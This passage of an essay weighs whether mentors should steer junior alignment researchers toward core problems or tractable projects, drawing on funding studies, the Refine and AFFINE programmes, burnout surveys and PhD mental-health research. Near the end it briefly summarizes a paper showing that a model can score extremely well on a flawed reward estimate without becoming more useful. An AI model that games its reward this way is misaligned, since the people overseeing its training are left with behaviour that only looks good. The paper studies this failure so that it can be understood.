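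A fellowship also has to decide who is good enough to keep, and it can't tell from effort alone, because someone can work very hard on the vault problem without being any good at research. A researcher's mentor has seen her think, so he can judge her ability better than an outsider can, but not as well as he could if some of her ideas had worked.

### Patience for people with a record

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) is the best-known study of the results of patient funding. It compares American life scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private foundation, with those funded by NIH project grants. The Institute typically appointed scientists for five years, usually renewed them at least once, and let them change direction whenever they liked. A typical NIH project grant lasted three years, paid for a specific plan of work, and was hard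 to renew after a failure.

The study follows 73 scientists whom the institute appointed between 1993 and 1995. It compares them with 393 winners of prestigious prizes for young scientists, who still had to raise most of their money elsewhere, especially from the NIH. Azoulay and colleagues left out people who had no good match in the other group and gave more weight to prize winners whose earlier records resembled those of the institute's scientists. By their preferred estimate, an appointment increased the number of papers a scientist published by 39% and nearly doubled the number among the most-cited 1%.

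The institute's scientists also published 35% more flops, meaning papers that did worse, relative to other papers of the same year, than anything they had written before their appointment. If the institute had merely picked better scientists, one would expect fewer flops, so this is fairly good evidence that its scientists were taking more risks.

The two groups did equally well for about three years, and the institute's scientists pulled ahead only after four or five. These scientists already ran their own laboratories, yet their advantage took at least twenty times the length of a ten-week fellowship to appear.

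The institute eventually expected results. At the first review, 15.5% of scientists lost their appointments, and how much they had published made no clear difference. At the second, 28% of those who remained lost theirs, and productive scientists had a clear advantage. Azoulay and colleagues tested Manso's theory that the best way to encourage exploration is to tolerate early failure and reward long-run success. A fellowship could copy this by promising not to review the graduate's results for a year, but it would still have to review them after that.

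It is much less clear that the findings apply to someone like her. The institute's scientists had published an average of 33 papers before their appointment, and most were close to getting tenure. The institute could overlook a few bad years because it already had strong evidence that these scientists could do good research. A funder offering beginners the same terms would have no such evidence, and would end up paying many people for years before learning that they weren't suited to the work. Azoulay and colleagues warn that their results may not hold even for the wider population of scientists eligible for grants.

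The institute's scientists also got detailed criticism from some of the best people in their fields, while the graduate working on the vault problem has little feedback except her mentor's opinion. Manso's theory predicts that people who explore without feedback waste more time on ideas that lead nowhere. The institute also gave its scientists more money, and they didn't publish more per dollar than the others, so some of the benefit may have come from the extra funding.

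Mario Capecchi used a grant he won with safer projects to pursue a risky one. In 1980 he asked the NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two, which built on his earlier work, but thought the third, a way to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells, was almost certain to fail. They gave him the grant and advised him to drop the third project. He put nearly all his effort into it instead, had strong evidence within four years, and shared a Nobel Prize for the work in 2007. By his own account, he would have lost his funding if the data hadn't come in time. A beginner with only a core problem to propose can't use this strategy, and we rarely hear about people who took the same risk and failed.

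### Refine

A few alignment programmes have tried to give newcomers the freedom that Alice lacked. One of the most ambitious was Refine, which the AI company Conjecture ran in 2022. It aimed to produce conceptual alignment researchers with their own radically different agendas, rather than more people to work on established ones. Five people took part, without individual mentors.

Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* gives the programme 0 out of 5 on this aim. Two participants were pursuing their own ideas, but these weren't radically different from existing approaches. One was still building an agenda, one had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and one felt they needed more training before working on alignment directly.

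The organiser was still happy with much of the programme, and its results were decent for a small pilot. The five participants wrote around 25 posts, about five each, for the Alignment Forum, a site for alignment research. Some established researchers said the participants had come to understand the problem deeply. All five participants said they would highly recommend the programme and had got more out of it than they would have from their alternatives.

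The result is weak evidence that programmes like this can't work. Even if each participant had a 10% chance of developing a radically new agenda, which would be remarkably high, there would be a 59% chance that all five would fail. The organiser also saw several faults in how Refine was run. It had advertised mostly to people already close to the effective altruism and rationalist communities, so it didn't attract the unusual thinkers it wanted. Most participants scored well on the traits that independent conceptual research requires, such as generating their own ideas and coping with the difficulties of working independently, but each had at least one to improve. The programme also spent too little time on exercises that would have helped them understand the problem early on.

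Conjecture didn't run the programme again. By then, MATS and other programmes were supporting conceptual research, and the organiser had come to doubt the aim of training people to find new directions. He thought this left the hardest question, what would actually solve alignment, to the next generation, and that his own research team should work on it directly. A mentor should probably consider the same objection before handing a core problem to a beginner. If the mentor has a promising idea, he may make more progress on the problem by pursuing it himself.

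### AFFINE

The AFFINE seminar relaxed the demand for results even more than Refine did. Its organisers wrote in a request for donations, *One Month to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment* (2026), that very likely no participant would produce novel and clearly promising research during the programme. They asked donors to judge the seminar by whether people came to understand the problem. A private funder agreed to pay for it on those terms.

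The thirty participants had talks, workshops and mentors, but the organisers wanted them to learn mainly from each other. They built an app where participants could offer to explain a topic or ask for an explanation. The organisers thought that teaching a subject makes people reorganise what they know about it, and that having a single mentor watch over each person might discourage independent thinking.

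Participants suspected they would still be judged on their output. Pierre Azoulay told MIT News that, for people to explore, "the researcher has to believe that short-term failure will not be punished." The organisers struggled to instil that belief. According to *AFFINE a retrospective*, participants tried to work out what the organisers secretly wanted and optimise for that. One attendee says the organisers called a compulsory meeting halfway through to tell everyone to stop chasing legible output.

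The participants may have had good reason to be suspicious. In its funding request, AFFINE planned to give about ten of the most promising people grants for a further eleven months. The organisers meant to choose those who had helped others learn, but anyone who hoped for a grant still had a reason to impress the organisers. It is hard for a programme to tell people to forget about results while it is choosing which of them to fund.

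The organisers believe their approach worked once they had said plainly what they wanted. One participant, Haru Kim, told AFFINE that the seminar was a great place to think deeply about fundamental models of the world "without asking for immediate output". On average, participants rated their willingness to recommend the seminar at 9.1 out of 10 and its long-term effect on their productivity at 8. But the organisers most wanted people to think freely and keep the whole problem in mind, and they admit they can't measure that. They point to the number of whiteboards that people filled. A funder who stops judging by papers needs some other evidence that the money did any good, and filled whiteboards and satisfied participants are rather weak evidence.

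Johannes C. Mayer, who has tried to teach alignment research, raised a different worry before the seminar. In a comment on AFFINE's request, he objected that the plan was mostly to study existing ideas. In his experience, the hard part is getting people to seriously try to solve the problem. They either get absorbed in an interesting, tractable question that doesn't matter much, or study mathematics because they at least know how to do that. If he is right, people will avoid the core problem even when nobody asks them for results, so changing what funders reward won't be enough.

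Mateusz Bagiński, one of the organisers, replied that the seminar was for understanding the problem and that the most promising participants would learn research skills in the eleven months that followed. When he announced in February 2026 that the seminar was funded, the eleven months after it had no funding. The seminar's budget was $179,520, or about $5,000 for each of the 35 people the organisers then planned to invite. They estimated that the ideal version of the full programme would cost about $1.6 million, so it was much easier for one donor to fund a month without results than for anyone to fund a year.

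That had not changed after the seminar. In a later funding request, AFFINE's organisers said they had scheduled a second seminar for January and asked for enough money to pay themselves the minimum wage for two months. They listed the longer fellowship as something they would like to start.

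## Despair, burnout and the decision to leave

Wentworth's Alice gave up on her problem after a few months, and he thinks she might have burned out if she had stayed. Suppose the graduate is eight weeks into the vault problem, sleeping badly and dreading her weekly meeting. Thinking about human extinction all day may be part of the reason, but at least four things could be making her miserable, and her mentor's choice of problem affects some of them much more than others.

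### Four sources of distress

The graduate may believe that AI will probably end in catastrophe. That belief is a common reason for entering the field, so she would probably have held it on the grid world too. But steering her to the core can strengthen it, because the argument for sending her there is that the hardest part of the problem remains almost untouched. Rodriguez (2026), a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, spoke to a couple of therapists who mostly treat people working on existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival. They said that some patients become hopeless as they realise the problem is harder than they had thought, a realisation the graduate has about once every ten days on the vault problem.

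She may also be unhappy because she isn't making progress. Steering contributes most directly to this kind of unhappiness, since she would have had results every few days if she had worked on the grid world. Lack of progress may also deprive her of the usual relief from fear. Some people who work on large global problems report that their anxiety fell once they started doing something about them, even something small. Spencer Greenberg, who founded the psychology website Clearer Thinking, told 80,000 Hours that he thinks depression tends to set in when people feel they can no longer produce anything of value. He compares it to being trapped in a cave with enough to eat and nothing worth doing. Behavioural activation, one of the most effective treatments for depression, gets people doing worthwhile or pleasant things again, and they usually enjoy them more than they predicted. A mentee whose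 working days all end with another failed idea gets few such experiences from her job.

Insecure income is a third possibility. Fellows on tractable projects also live on short grants and temporary contracts, but steering makes the worry worse if a researcher has nothing to show when her stipend ends.

Finally, her mentor may treat all other work as worthless. He could steer her without this attitude by telling her that the vault problem matters most but that a good detector would still be useful. If he thinks everything else is a waste of time, and she comes to agree, she will respect only work on which she can't make progress. She may also find it hard to argue with him, as the MIRI team did when Soares became visibly distressed. Her surroundings can have a similar effect. *What happens after we bring people into AI safety*, an account of a summer residency at the research centre Constellation,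 describes how the stay changed which career choices seemed reasonable to the writer. It also mentions a fair amount of burnout among the residents, some of whom felt isolated.

These sources of distress call for different remedies. Rodriguez copes with the thought of catastrophe by focusing on the possible futures where people's efforts make a difference, and doing her part in those. That could help the graduate with her fear of extinction. It wouldn't help much with being stuck, because even if the vault problem can be solved in many of those futures, she may not be able to solve it before the closing symposium.

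### What about 80 people reported

The survey closest to the subject comes from Greenberg's team at Clearer Thinking, which posted an open link on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site that many people in AI safety read. The anonymous survey asked about the "psychological challenges" of working on high-impact problems, including AI safety, climate change, animal welfare and global health. People who had left such work could also answer. About 80 people took part, though the number answering a given question ranged from 60 to 110. Most were between 25 and 45 and had spent less than ten years in their field.

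Fifty-nine per cent reported some burnout, and 29% reported hopelessness or depression, a single survey item. Forty-five per cent had at least considered cutting back or leaving because of the psychological challenges, and 52% said these did at least moderate harm to their effectiveness. The most common complaint, at 68%, was difficulty switching off from work. Greenberg told 80,000 Hours that very few respondents appeared to have a clinical anxiety or depressive disorder. A couple of respondents complained that they had no way to say in the survey that the work had improved their mental health.

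These figures are a poor guide to how common distress is in AI safety. People with psychological difficulties were more likely to click on a link about them, although some of the worst affected may have stopped reading the forum. Even if the 80 had been a random sample, the true share with hopelessness or depression could easily have been from 19% to 39%. Greenberg's results also combine AI safety with other causes, and they don't show who was working on a core problem.

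When people discussed the results on the forum, one commenter set them beside surveys of early-career academics that an AI model had found.

| Experience | Clearer Thinking respondents | Early-career academics |
|---|---|---|
| Trouble switching off | 68% | 78% of PhD students ranked work–life balance among their top five concerns |
| Imposter syndrome | 60% | 42% of PhD students often had imposter thoughts |
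| Loneliness or isolation | 32% | 24% of doctoral researchers were severely or very severely lonely, during the pandemic |
| Hopelessness or depression | 29% | 24% of PhD students had clinically significant symptoms of depression |
| Thoughts of leaving | 45%, including thoughts of cutting back | 51% of postdocs, because of work-related mental health concerns |

The questions differ too much for an exact comparison, but the academics don't look obviously better off. The commenter suspected that people in AI safety blame their distress on the importance of their work because that explanation is flattering, when long hours, competition for status and uncertain careers might explain much of it. Someone else replied that academia is notoriously bad for mental health, partly because it pays badly and offers little security. AI safety has more money, so similar rates of distress would suggest that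 the subject itself does some harm. The first commenter answered that many people in AI safety also move from one temporary position to the next.

The surveys can't settle this, but the commenter's explanation is plausible. If it's right, it's fairly good news for mentors, because they can do more about a mentee's hours, supervision and choice of project than about the chance of human extinction.

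### What doctoral study does to people

The evidence is much better for doctoral students, who also spend a long time on uncertain research under one senior person. *The Impact of PhD Studies on Mental Health* (Bergvall, Fernström and colleagues, 2024) used Swedish medical records to compare 20,085 people who started a doctorate between 2006 and 2017 with 306,430 people who had a master's degree but never started a doctorate. The two groups were matched by sex, year of birth, and the field and year of the master's degree. For each year, the records show whether someone collected a prescription for antidepressants, anti-anxiety drugs or sleeping pills.

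A simple comparison of students with other people would mix up two explanations, since doctorates might harm people or might attract people who were already unwell. Bergvall and colleagues therefore compared each student with the same student before the doctorate. In simplified form, their model is

medication = aᵢ + θₛ + βⱼ + error.

Here aᵢ stands for everything about person i that stays the same, θₛ for the general trend in prescriptions in calendar year s, and βⱼ for the change that goes with being j years from the start of a doctorate. For people who never started one, β is always zero.

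Before starting their doctorates, students collected these drugs about as often as the matched graduates. Their use then rose every year. By the fifth year the increase had reached 2.5 percentage points, or 39.5% of the level in the year before they started. Use fell after that, when most of them were finishing, but was still somewhat raised seven to ten years after the start. The increase appeared in every broad field except medicine and health.

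Bergvall and colleagues also checked other explanations. Graduating from a master's course had no such effect, so the upheaval of finishing a degree probably wasn't responsible. Students' use of most other drugs rose much less, and their hospital admissions for mental disorders also rose, though from a very low starting point, which suggests that they hadn't just become readier to see a doctor. For comparison, the researchers looked at people who had unexpectedly lost a parent. Their use of psychiatric medication rose by 28% in the year of the death and was back to normal by the second year after it. The doctorate's effect was larger in relative terms and lasted longer, but the bereavement effect was slightly larger in percentage points, at 3.

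A second Swedish study is more reassuring about the overall level of illness. Keloharju, Knüpfer and colleagues (2024), in *PhD studies hurt mental health, but less than previously feared*, found that 6.7% of Swedish doctoral students were diagnosed with depression or treated for it in a given year, compared with 5.6% of their peers with master's degrees. The whole gap appeared during the doctorate. Surveys had put the share of doctoral students with significant depressive symptoms at 24%. Medical records miss people who never seek treatment, so Keloharju and colleagues multiplied their figure by 1.2 to account for the different measures and by 1.29 because younger adults may be less likely to get treatment. The adjusted figure was 10.4%, less than half the survey figure. If surveys of thousands of students can overstate depression this much, an open-link survey with about 80 respondents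 could well overstate it too.

So a research apprenticeship can harm people who were no less healthy than their peers beforehand. The Swedish records don't show whether a student's project was going well, so they can't show how much of the harm comes from being stuck. Students living on scholarships or grants were no more likely to start medication than those with formal employment, but students employed by a company were 28% less likely to start than those employed by a university. Bergvall and colleagues think worry about future prospects may explain this. If so, the graduate's uncertainty about what comes after the fellowship may weigh on her more than the terms of her stipend.

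### Progress on something that makes sense

Evidence about progress itself comes from a much smaller study, *Doctoral students' experiences leading to completion or attrition* (2016). Devos, Boudrenghien and colleagues interviewed 21 former doctoral students from two Belgian universities, 8 who had finished and 13 who had quit. Each chose or drew a line showing the ups and downs of their doctorate, then explained it.

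Students who finished differed most from those who quit in whether they felt they were moving forward, without too much distress, on a project that made sense to them. Support from fellow students made the work more pleasant but was about equally common in both groups. Supervisors mattered a great deal to nearly everyone. Some students saw theirs as an obstacle, for example when the supervisor insisted on a direction they found irrelevant or kept them from one they thought promising.

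This finding is only suggestive because it rests on the recollections of 21 people, and someone who quit may remember the project as more pointless than it seemed at the time. Still, it is a reason not to steer junior researchers carelessly in either direction. The vault problem may make sense to the graduate without her feeling that she is making any progress. But if she firmly believes that only core problems matter, a mentor who orders her to work on the grid world may give her steady progress on something she considers pointless.

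### The study nobody has done

No study found so far compares the mental health of mentees working on core problems with that of mentees working on tractable ones. Distress about AI's future more generally also seems to lack research. *Knowing too much alone* reports finding no study of it among people in AI safety, and reasons instead from soldiers awaiting deployment and from climate scientists.

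A useful comparison would randomly assign mentees who were willing to take either kind of project. Otherwise the core group might be more pessimistic from the start, and any difference at the end would be hard to attribute to the projects. Each mentor should supervise people in both groups for the same number of hours, so that the effects of a difficult mentor aren't mistaken for those of a difficult problem. Researchers would need to measure mental health before the programme, during it and about a year later, with separate questions about catastrophe, progress, money and the mentor. They would also have to track down the people who left.

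Recruiting enough people would be difficult. The study would need about 160 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in hopelessness from 30% to 45%. Filling the groups would take nearly three MATS cohorts the size of summer 2026's. An easier version could follow fellows who had chosen their own projects and compare each person with their earlier self, as the Swedish researchers did. It would be less convincing, but far better than anything available now.

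### Leaving

The graduate could leave the vault problem, core work in general, or AI safety altogether. Which of these would help depends on what is wrong. If she is stuck, a different project may be enough, and if the trouble is her mentor, she may need a new one. If she mainly fears catastrophe, she will probably still fear it in her next job.

*Burnout, depression, and AI safety*, an advice post, suggests two ways to tell whether hopelessness comes from the work. She can ask whether she feels hopeless about other things too, in which case it is more likely a symptom of depression. She can also consider when it began, because if she felt fine for years while thinking the vault problem was a long shot, something else has probably changed. These checks don't replace seeing a doctor or therapist, particularly if she feels hopeless about everything.

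If the hopelessness is about the project, the post recommends estimating honestly how likely the work is to help, and stopping if the chance is too low. The feeling then counts as information about the project. If the chance is low but the attempt still seems worthwhile, she should look for an approach she enjoys for its own sake, because few people can keep going on expected value alone. Taking a few weeks off may do little, since she will return to the same project.

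The post also says that burnout in AI safety usually comes from lack of hope rather than overwork. Greenberg's survey doesn't fit this very well. Even if every respondent who reported hopelessness or depression was also burned out, they would make up only about half of the burned-out group, and trouble switching off was more common than either. A mentor shouldn't assume that an exhausted mentee has lost faith in her problem, because she may just be working too much.

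Her departure could be a loss to the field. She has spent months learning why attractive ideas fail, and she might have started making progress in her second or third year. Distress can also drive out people who are good at the work, so those who stay aren't necessarily the most able. In Sweden, doctoral students who used psychiatric medication were 50% more likely than average to drop out, according to Bergvall and colleagues. This is only a correlation, and trouble with the research may have caused both the illness and the departure.

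Leaving can also be the right decision, as it arguably was for Alice and would be for a graduate who turned out to be an excellent engineer. A mentor who treats every departure as a lack of courage will keep some people in work that doesn't suit them.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen advocates core work but is unusually relaxed about people declining it. He begins his advice by saying he doesn't especially think readers should try to solve the technical problem, because he thinks stopping the development of more capable AI is more important. He tells those who do try to keep "lines of retreat" open wherever they can, and hopes that knowing in advance what the work would require of them will keep people from feeling too bad about declining it. He adds that some won't be cut out for the research and that this is "ok."

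For the graduate, a line of retreat might be a deferred place on a doctoral programme, some savings, or enough coding practice to apply for engineering jobs. Another is a reference from her mentor, who could promise in the first week to write her an honest one whether or not she stays with the problem.

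## Whether tractable projects are the better apprenticeship

The graduate could also finish the grid world project and several like it first, then turn to the vault problem in two or three years with more skill and a track record. Many senior researchers recommend something like this, including some who think theory matters a great deal.

That plan helps with the core only if what she learns from easier projects is useful on the vault problem. She also has to move on to that problem eventually, without losing so much time or standing in the move that it cancels what she gained.

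These conditions trade off against each other. Suppose that a share m of the people who start on tractable projects later turn to a core problem, and that each of them then achieves g times as much there as someone who started on the core and stayed. The factor g already allows for the years spent elsewhere and the trouble of switching. If a share s of the people who start on the core are still working on it, the easier start produces more progress on the core when

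m × g > s.

In the invented funding example, s was only 3%, because nearly everyone who started on a core problem lost their funding after one round. Even if the training were worth nothing, so that g was 1, starting on easier projects would be better as long as more than 3% of those who did so moved to core problems. A patient funder would raise that threshold. If half of those who started on core problems could stay, and training doubled what a person could do, more than a quarter of those who started on easier projects would have to move.

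Nobody seems to have measured m or g in alignment. Experienced researchers have opinions about g, based mostly on their own careers, and studies of other sciences give some idea of what researchers lose when they change direction.

### What to practise on

Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, tells newcomers to look first for concrete work with fast feedback and see how quickly they make progress. Many junior researchers he sees want to do conceptual research, meaning work that proceeds mainly by argument, definition and proof. He advises them to assume it is useless until it ends in code or a theorem, and to expect to write the code or prove the theorem themselves. A senior researcher with years of hands-on experience may be able to think about solutions at a high level, but Ngo thinks a junior who plans to start that way will predictably drift away from useful work.

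Ngo thinks asking the right question often matters more than getting a concrete result, and that even partial success in alignment theory could be a big deal. But he thinks such work takes exceptional mathematical skill, a deep understanding of machine-learning theory and subtle philosophical intuitions, which few people have in their first year. AFFINE lists him as a mentor at its seminar, so he presumably sees some value in newcomers spending a month on the whole problem. By his standard, though, the graduate's eight abandoned ideas have little value unless she can turn one of them into a proof.

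Mathematicians have long given their students similar advice. Terence Tao, in *Does One Have to be a Genius to Do Maths?* (2007), wrote that one needs to "cut one's teeth" on the unglamorous parts of a field before having any real chance at its famous problems. He told doubters to look at the early publications of today's great mathematicians. He also warned that the romantic picture of the lone genius leads some people to obsess over big problems and others to leave mathematics discouraged. Elsewhere in his career advice, Tao allows that obsession with a single problem has sometimes succeeded, but for people who already had a record of strong papers in the area and a secure job, neither of which the graduate has.

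The early papers of great mathematicians are weaker evidence for starting small than they seem. Almost everyone who gets a doctorate in mathematics starts with modest papers, including the many who never solve a famous problem, so the papers can't show that starting small caused the great mathematicians' later success.

Tao also warns in the same essay that people who are used to easy success may not develop the patience they need for truly difficult problems. The mathematician Peter Sarnak writes in *Advice to a Young Mathematician #5* (2010) that most big breakthroughs take many false steps and long periods of little or even negative progress. Someone who has only done two-week sprints has had no practice at that. This is a reason to make each of the graduate's projects longer and harder than the last, but not a reason to start her on the hardest problem.

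Tao's advice also assumes that a field's unglamorous parts belong to the same subject as its famous problems, which may not be true of alignment. It is plainly true of number theory, where the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem built on generations of unglamorous work. People in alignment disagree about whether the grid world is part of the vault problem or a different subject that also involves a diamond.

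John Wentworth would probably choose neither project for her. He thinks people usually start making progress on a core problem by noticing that it resembles something they know from another technical field, then borrowing the tools that worked there. A beginner therefore needs wide technical knowledge more than experience with AI models. He believes she can learn most of it on her own if she stays motivated, which is where he sees most self-taught people fail. For practice at solving new problems, he suggests picking some interesting ones, preferably not about AI, and working on them for a while.

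Thomas Kwa came to a partly similar view after his year at MIRI. He told Bird Concept and colleagues that, besides general research experience, deep knowledge of another subject, such as reinforcement learning or microeconomics, might help anyone joining a project like his because they could bring in new ideas.

Wentworth's plan relies heavily on skills transferring between fields. A technique from statistical physics may well carry over to AI, since an equation works the same way wherever it applies. Judgment about which problem to drop may not, because people learn it from feedback in a particular field, and Kahneman and Klein found that expertise in most professions is patchy even within a single job. One reader of Wentworth's post also doubted that technical breadth matters most, and thought core work depends largely on being willing to stay confused for years, as Einstein was for about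 a decade before special relativity. Raemon's puzzles might train that willingness a little, but a short sprint won't.

Benson-Tilsen wants beginners to practise on the core from the start by proposing and breaking complete designs for a useful, safe AI, and to mostly leave components alone. Otherwise, he says, they won't learn about "shell games", named after the street trick in which the pea is never under the cup that people are watching. For example, one team might design a question-answerer that is honest as long as a separate detector catches any tampering with the vault, while another designs a detector that works as long as somebody supplies honest answers to train it on. Each team can report success, but neither has solved the problem, because each has moved the hard part into the other's component, and someone who only builds detectors may never notice this.

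Another of Benson-Tilsen's objections may apply to the grid world. He describes a researcher who thinks for a long time about a chess-playing AI before realising that it is too simple to be very relevant. He suggests considering a much broader conclusion, that people can't learn much of what they need to know about minds from anything that isn't mind-like. He presents this as a hypothesis to attack, but if it is true, the graduate could learn to do research by working on her detector and still learn nothing about the vault.

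His recommendation is less demanding than it sounds, however. He suggests breaking five proposals, doing something else, and then coming back for more. A mentee could do that during an ordinary fellowship project. The danger of shell games is therefore a reason to show beginners complete proposals early, but not to keep them from finishing other work.

Jeremy Gillen's plan falls somewhere in between, since it is to practise on problems like the core ones but with firmer foundations. *How To Choose A Subproblem* offers a way to find such problems. It describes a typical theoretical problem as a question about a system, such as what the entropy of a black hole is. In the vault problem, the question is how to train any AI, however capable, to report what it knows. The grid world keeps roughly the same question but replaces the AI with a tiny model.

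Whether that makes it good practice depends on whether the smaller system poses the same difficulty, which her mentor can partly control. If the graduate trains an ordinary classifier on thefts that she has labelled herself, she will practise machine learning but won't have to work out what to do when nobody can supply the labels. If her mentor forbids such labels and asks her to catch thefts by looking for a change in the mechanism behind the sensor readings, as the Alignment Research Center would prefer, she faces a small part of the real problem and can still check every answer against the true state of the grid.

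All five positions rest on personal experience, and none of these people has compared mentees trained in different ways. They disagree far more about subject matter than about pace. Even Benson-Tilsen's exercise usually ends with a definite result, because the proposal fails and the beginner learns why. None of them recommends spending three weeks on a problem without finding a part to test, as the graduate did.

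### Whether she would move on

Advocates of core work worry most that a beginner who starts elsewhere will stay there. Benson-Tilsen says people often go for years without questioning assumptions that would greatly affect what they want to think about, and by then they are too stuck in a research life built on those assumptions. After two years of successful detector projects, the graduate would have collaborators who want another detector and a funder who expects one. Leaving detectors at the end of her first fellowship would mean giving up ten weeks of experience, but leaving later might mean giving up a salary and the one subject on which people ask her opinion.

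Her beliefs could change as well. People tend to think their own work matters, and someone who has spent years improving detectors may come to see the vault problem as mostly a matter of better detectors. She might be right, so a mentor who calls this lock-in has to explain how he knows she hasn't learned something from her experiments.

Leo Gao, who advises newcomers to expect many dead ends, has a more basic reply, which is that she may not need to move. He points to the history of AI, in which some language and vision researchers insisted for years that neural networks learned only surface patterns, so making the networks bigger was no progress toward real intelligence. That position became harder to hold. Several of the papers that later looked most important, including the paper on the language model GPT-2, were unpopular or almost unnoticed among academics when they came out. Gao thinks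 interpretability could turn out the same way, though nobody can tell yet whether it will grow into a solution or be a dead end.

Wentworth agreed with much of this. He said that if the world had about ten times as long as it seems to have, interpretability would plausibly be on track to handle the core problems. He proposed testing other work by whether it will still be relevant once researchers have solved the rest of the problem and several other things have changed unpredictably. A mentor could apply this test to a first project. A detector that relies on the colours in one grid world would fail it, while a general way of telling whether two predictions come from the same mechanism might pass.

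Junior researchers who start on tractable projects risk getting locked into them, but the size of that risk depends on the project and on whether the work leads toward the core problems. Counting the MATS alumni who began with experiments and later took up theory would be more useful than further argument.

### What a change of direction costs

If the graduate does move to the core after some years, research on other scientists suggests she may pay for it. Hill and colleagues (2025), in *The pivot penalty in research*, studied millions of papers and patents to see what happens when researchers move away from what they have done before. For papers, they compared the journals that a new paper cites with the journals that the same author's earlier papers cited. In simplified form,

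pivot = 1 − similarity,

where the similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of journals, each treated as a vector of citation counts. A pivot of 0 means that the author is drawing on the same mix of journals as before, and a pivot of 1 means that the two lists have nothing in common.

The further researchers moved from their earlier work, the worse their papers did. Hill and colleagues counted a paper as a hit if it was among the 5% most cited in its field and year. In recent data, about 7% of the papers closest to their authors' earlier work were hits, compared with about 2% of those furthest from it. The penalty appeared in nearly every field and at every career stage, and it has grown over the past five decades. It also appeared among scientists who turned to COVID-19 research in 2020, when the pandemic gave people in many fields a reason to switch.

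If the largest penalty applied to the graduate in full, her earlier training would have to more than triple what she could achieve on the vault problem just to offset it. That is surely too pessimistic, because citations measure attention from an established field, and much core work has only a handful of readers. The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), a review of an earlier version of the study, praises its data and breadth but criticizes it for exploring the benefits of pivoting too little. It also suggests that the timing of rewards might explain part of the result, since early citation counts will undervalue a pivot whose benefits take longer to appear. The reviewer would also have preferred the analysis to use fields instead of journals.

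The graduate would also have little to pivot away from, because one or two projects don't establish much of a direction. If she means to change, she should probably do it after two or three projects rather than after ten years. The penalty also favours Gillen's approach, because someone who practises on problems close to the core has less far to pivot. It is a bigger problem for Wentworth, because a physicist who turned to alignment after a postdoc would cite almost none of the same journals as before, which is about as far as anyone can pivot. Wentworth could reply that he cares about a few exceptional successes, and that an average over all scientists is weak evidence about those.

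The same penalty may apply to people who start on the core and leave. The graduate might work on the vault problem for two years, then apply to build detectors and compete with applicants who have been building them all along.

Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020), in *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, followed 37,157 mentors and protégés in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics, who had published more than 1.1 million papers between 1960 and 2017. Protégés did better when they studied topics unlike their mentor's, which seems at first to contradict the pivot penalty. They did worse when they wrote a large share of their papers with their mentor. Going from no joint papers to only joint papers lowered the log odds of winning a scientific prize by 1.5, which cuts the odds by more than three quarters.

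The two findings can both be true, because Hill and colleagues measured how far scientists moved from their own past work, while Ma and colleagues measured how far protégés were from their mentor. A student who picks her own topic early and sticks with it does well on both measures. The graduate could learn to do research on her mentor's detectors, then leave for a neighbouring problem of her own before she becomes his permanent coauthor. This also gives mentors some reason to be restrained about steering, since a mentor who insists on his favourite core problem produces a mentee who works on his topic, just like a mentor who insists on his own detectors.

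Ability may explain part of the result, though, because the most capable protégés are the ones who can safely leave their mentor's topic. Ma and colleagues tried to account for differences in talent when they studied what good mentors pass on. They sorted mentors into groups of six with similar records and reputations, where one mentor in each group later won a prize. Protégés who trained with the future winners before the prize got first jobs similar to those of the other protégés, so both sets of protégés probably looked equally promising. After statistical controls, those who had trained with a future prizewinner were 2.1 times as likely to win a prize themselves.

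For about ten years after graduation, however, they had weaker records than the others, averaging 28 citations a year against 37, before overtaking them. An advocate of core work could fairly cite this as evidence that a good apprenticeship may look unimpressive at first. But 28 citations a year is still a visible record, and the graduate on the vault problem might have none. The study also doesn't show what the future prizewinners taught, or whether they gave their students harder problems.

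A third study is closer to the plan of training in one area and then moving to another. *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers* looked at biomedical researchers who had one mentor during their doctorate and another afterwards. Trainees tended to be more likely to get an independent research position if the two mentors' publications had little in common, which suggests that they were combining ideas from two separate areas. The length of their training made no difference. Once they had a position, however, they went on to train more researchers if their work stayed similar to their doctoral mentor's.

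For the graduate, this would mean learning experiments from one mentor and theory from another, then doing something that needs both. This gives some support for starting with tractable work, provided she uses what she learned from it when she moves to a harder problem. But a biologist who combines two established areas has an audience in each, which a newcomer to a core alignment problem can't count on.

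### Where the MIRI team went

The team that spent a year on a core problem at MIRI started with a hard problem and not a tractable one. Its members' later careers can show whether a hard start shuts people out of other work, but not how valuable an easy start is.

After his year at MIRI, Kwa looked for cleaner, more tractable problems. In 2024 he published *Catastrophic Goodhart* with Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso. Developers often train a model to score well on an imperfect estimate of what people want, and penalize it for straying too far from its earlier behavior. *Catastrophic Goodhart* shows that this penalty can fail if the errors in the estimate are heavy-tailed, meaning that huge errors are rare but not vanishingly rare. A model can then earn an extremely high score without becoming any more useful.

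He was then first author on *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. The researchers timed skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and used those times to work out the length of task each AI model could complete with a 50% success rate. They found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Their result became one of the best-known measurements in the field.

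Several of the others also moved to work with quicker results. Vivek Hebbar went to Redwood Research; Buck Shlegeris of Redwood had earlier told the team what was wrong with its ideas. Thomas Larsen helped write *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how AI might develop. Peter Barnett joined MIRI's technical governance team, the direction that Wentworth's Alice took. Before that, in early 2024, he and Gillen published a long argument that training powerful AI will end in catastrophe by default unless there are fundamental advances. The argument drew directly on their earlier thinking.

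So a year on a core problem doesn't have to ruin a career, even if it produces no important result. But these were unusual people. MATS or MIRI had already selected most of them, and Kwa had joined partly because Hebbar impressed him. A list like this one would also miss mentees who never found another job in the field, and six careers would be too few to prove much even if they were typical.

It is also hard to say what the year contributed. Kwa might have written both papers sooner if he had started with them, or he might have chosen worse problems. Work on the papers also didn't come entirely after his time at MIRI, since he and Thomas had posted an early version of their mathematics in May 2023, when he was still there part-time.

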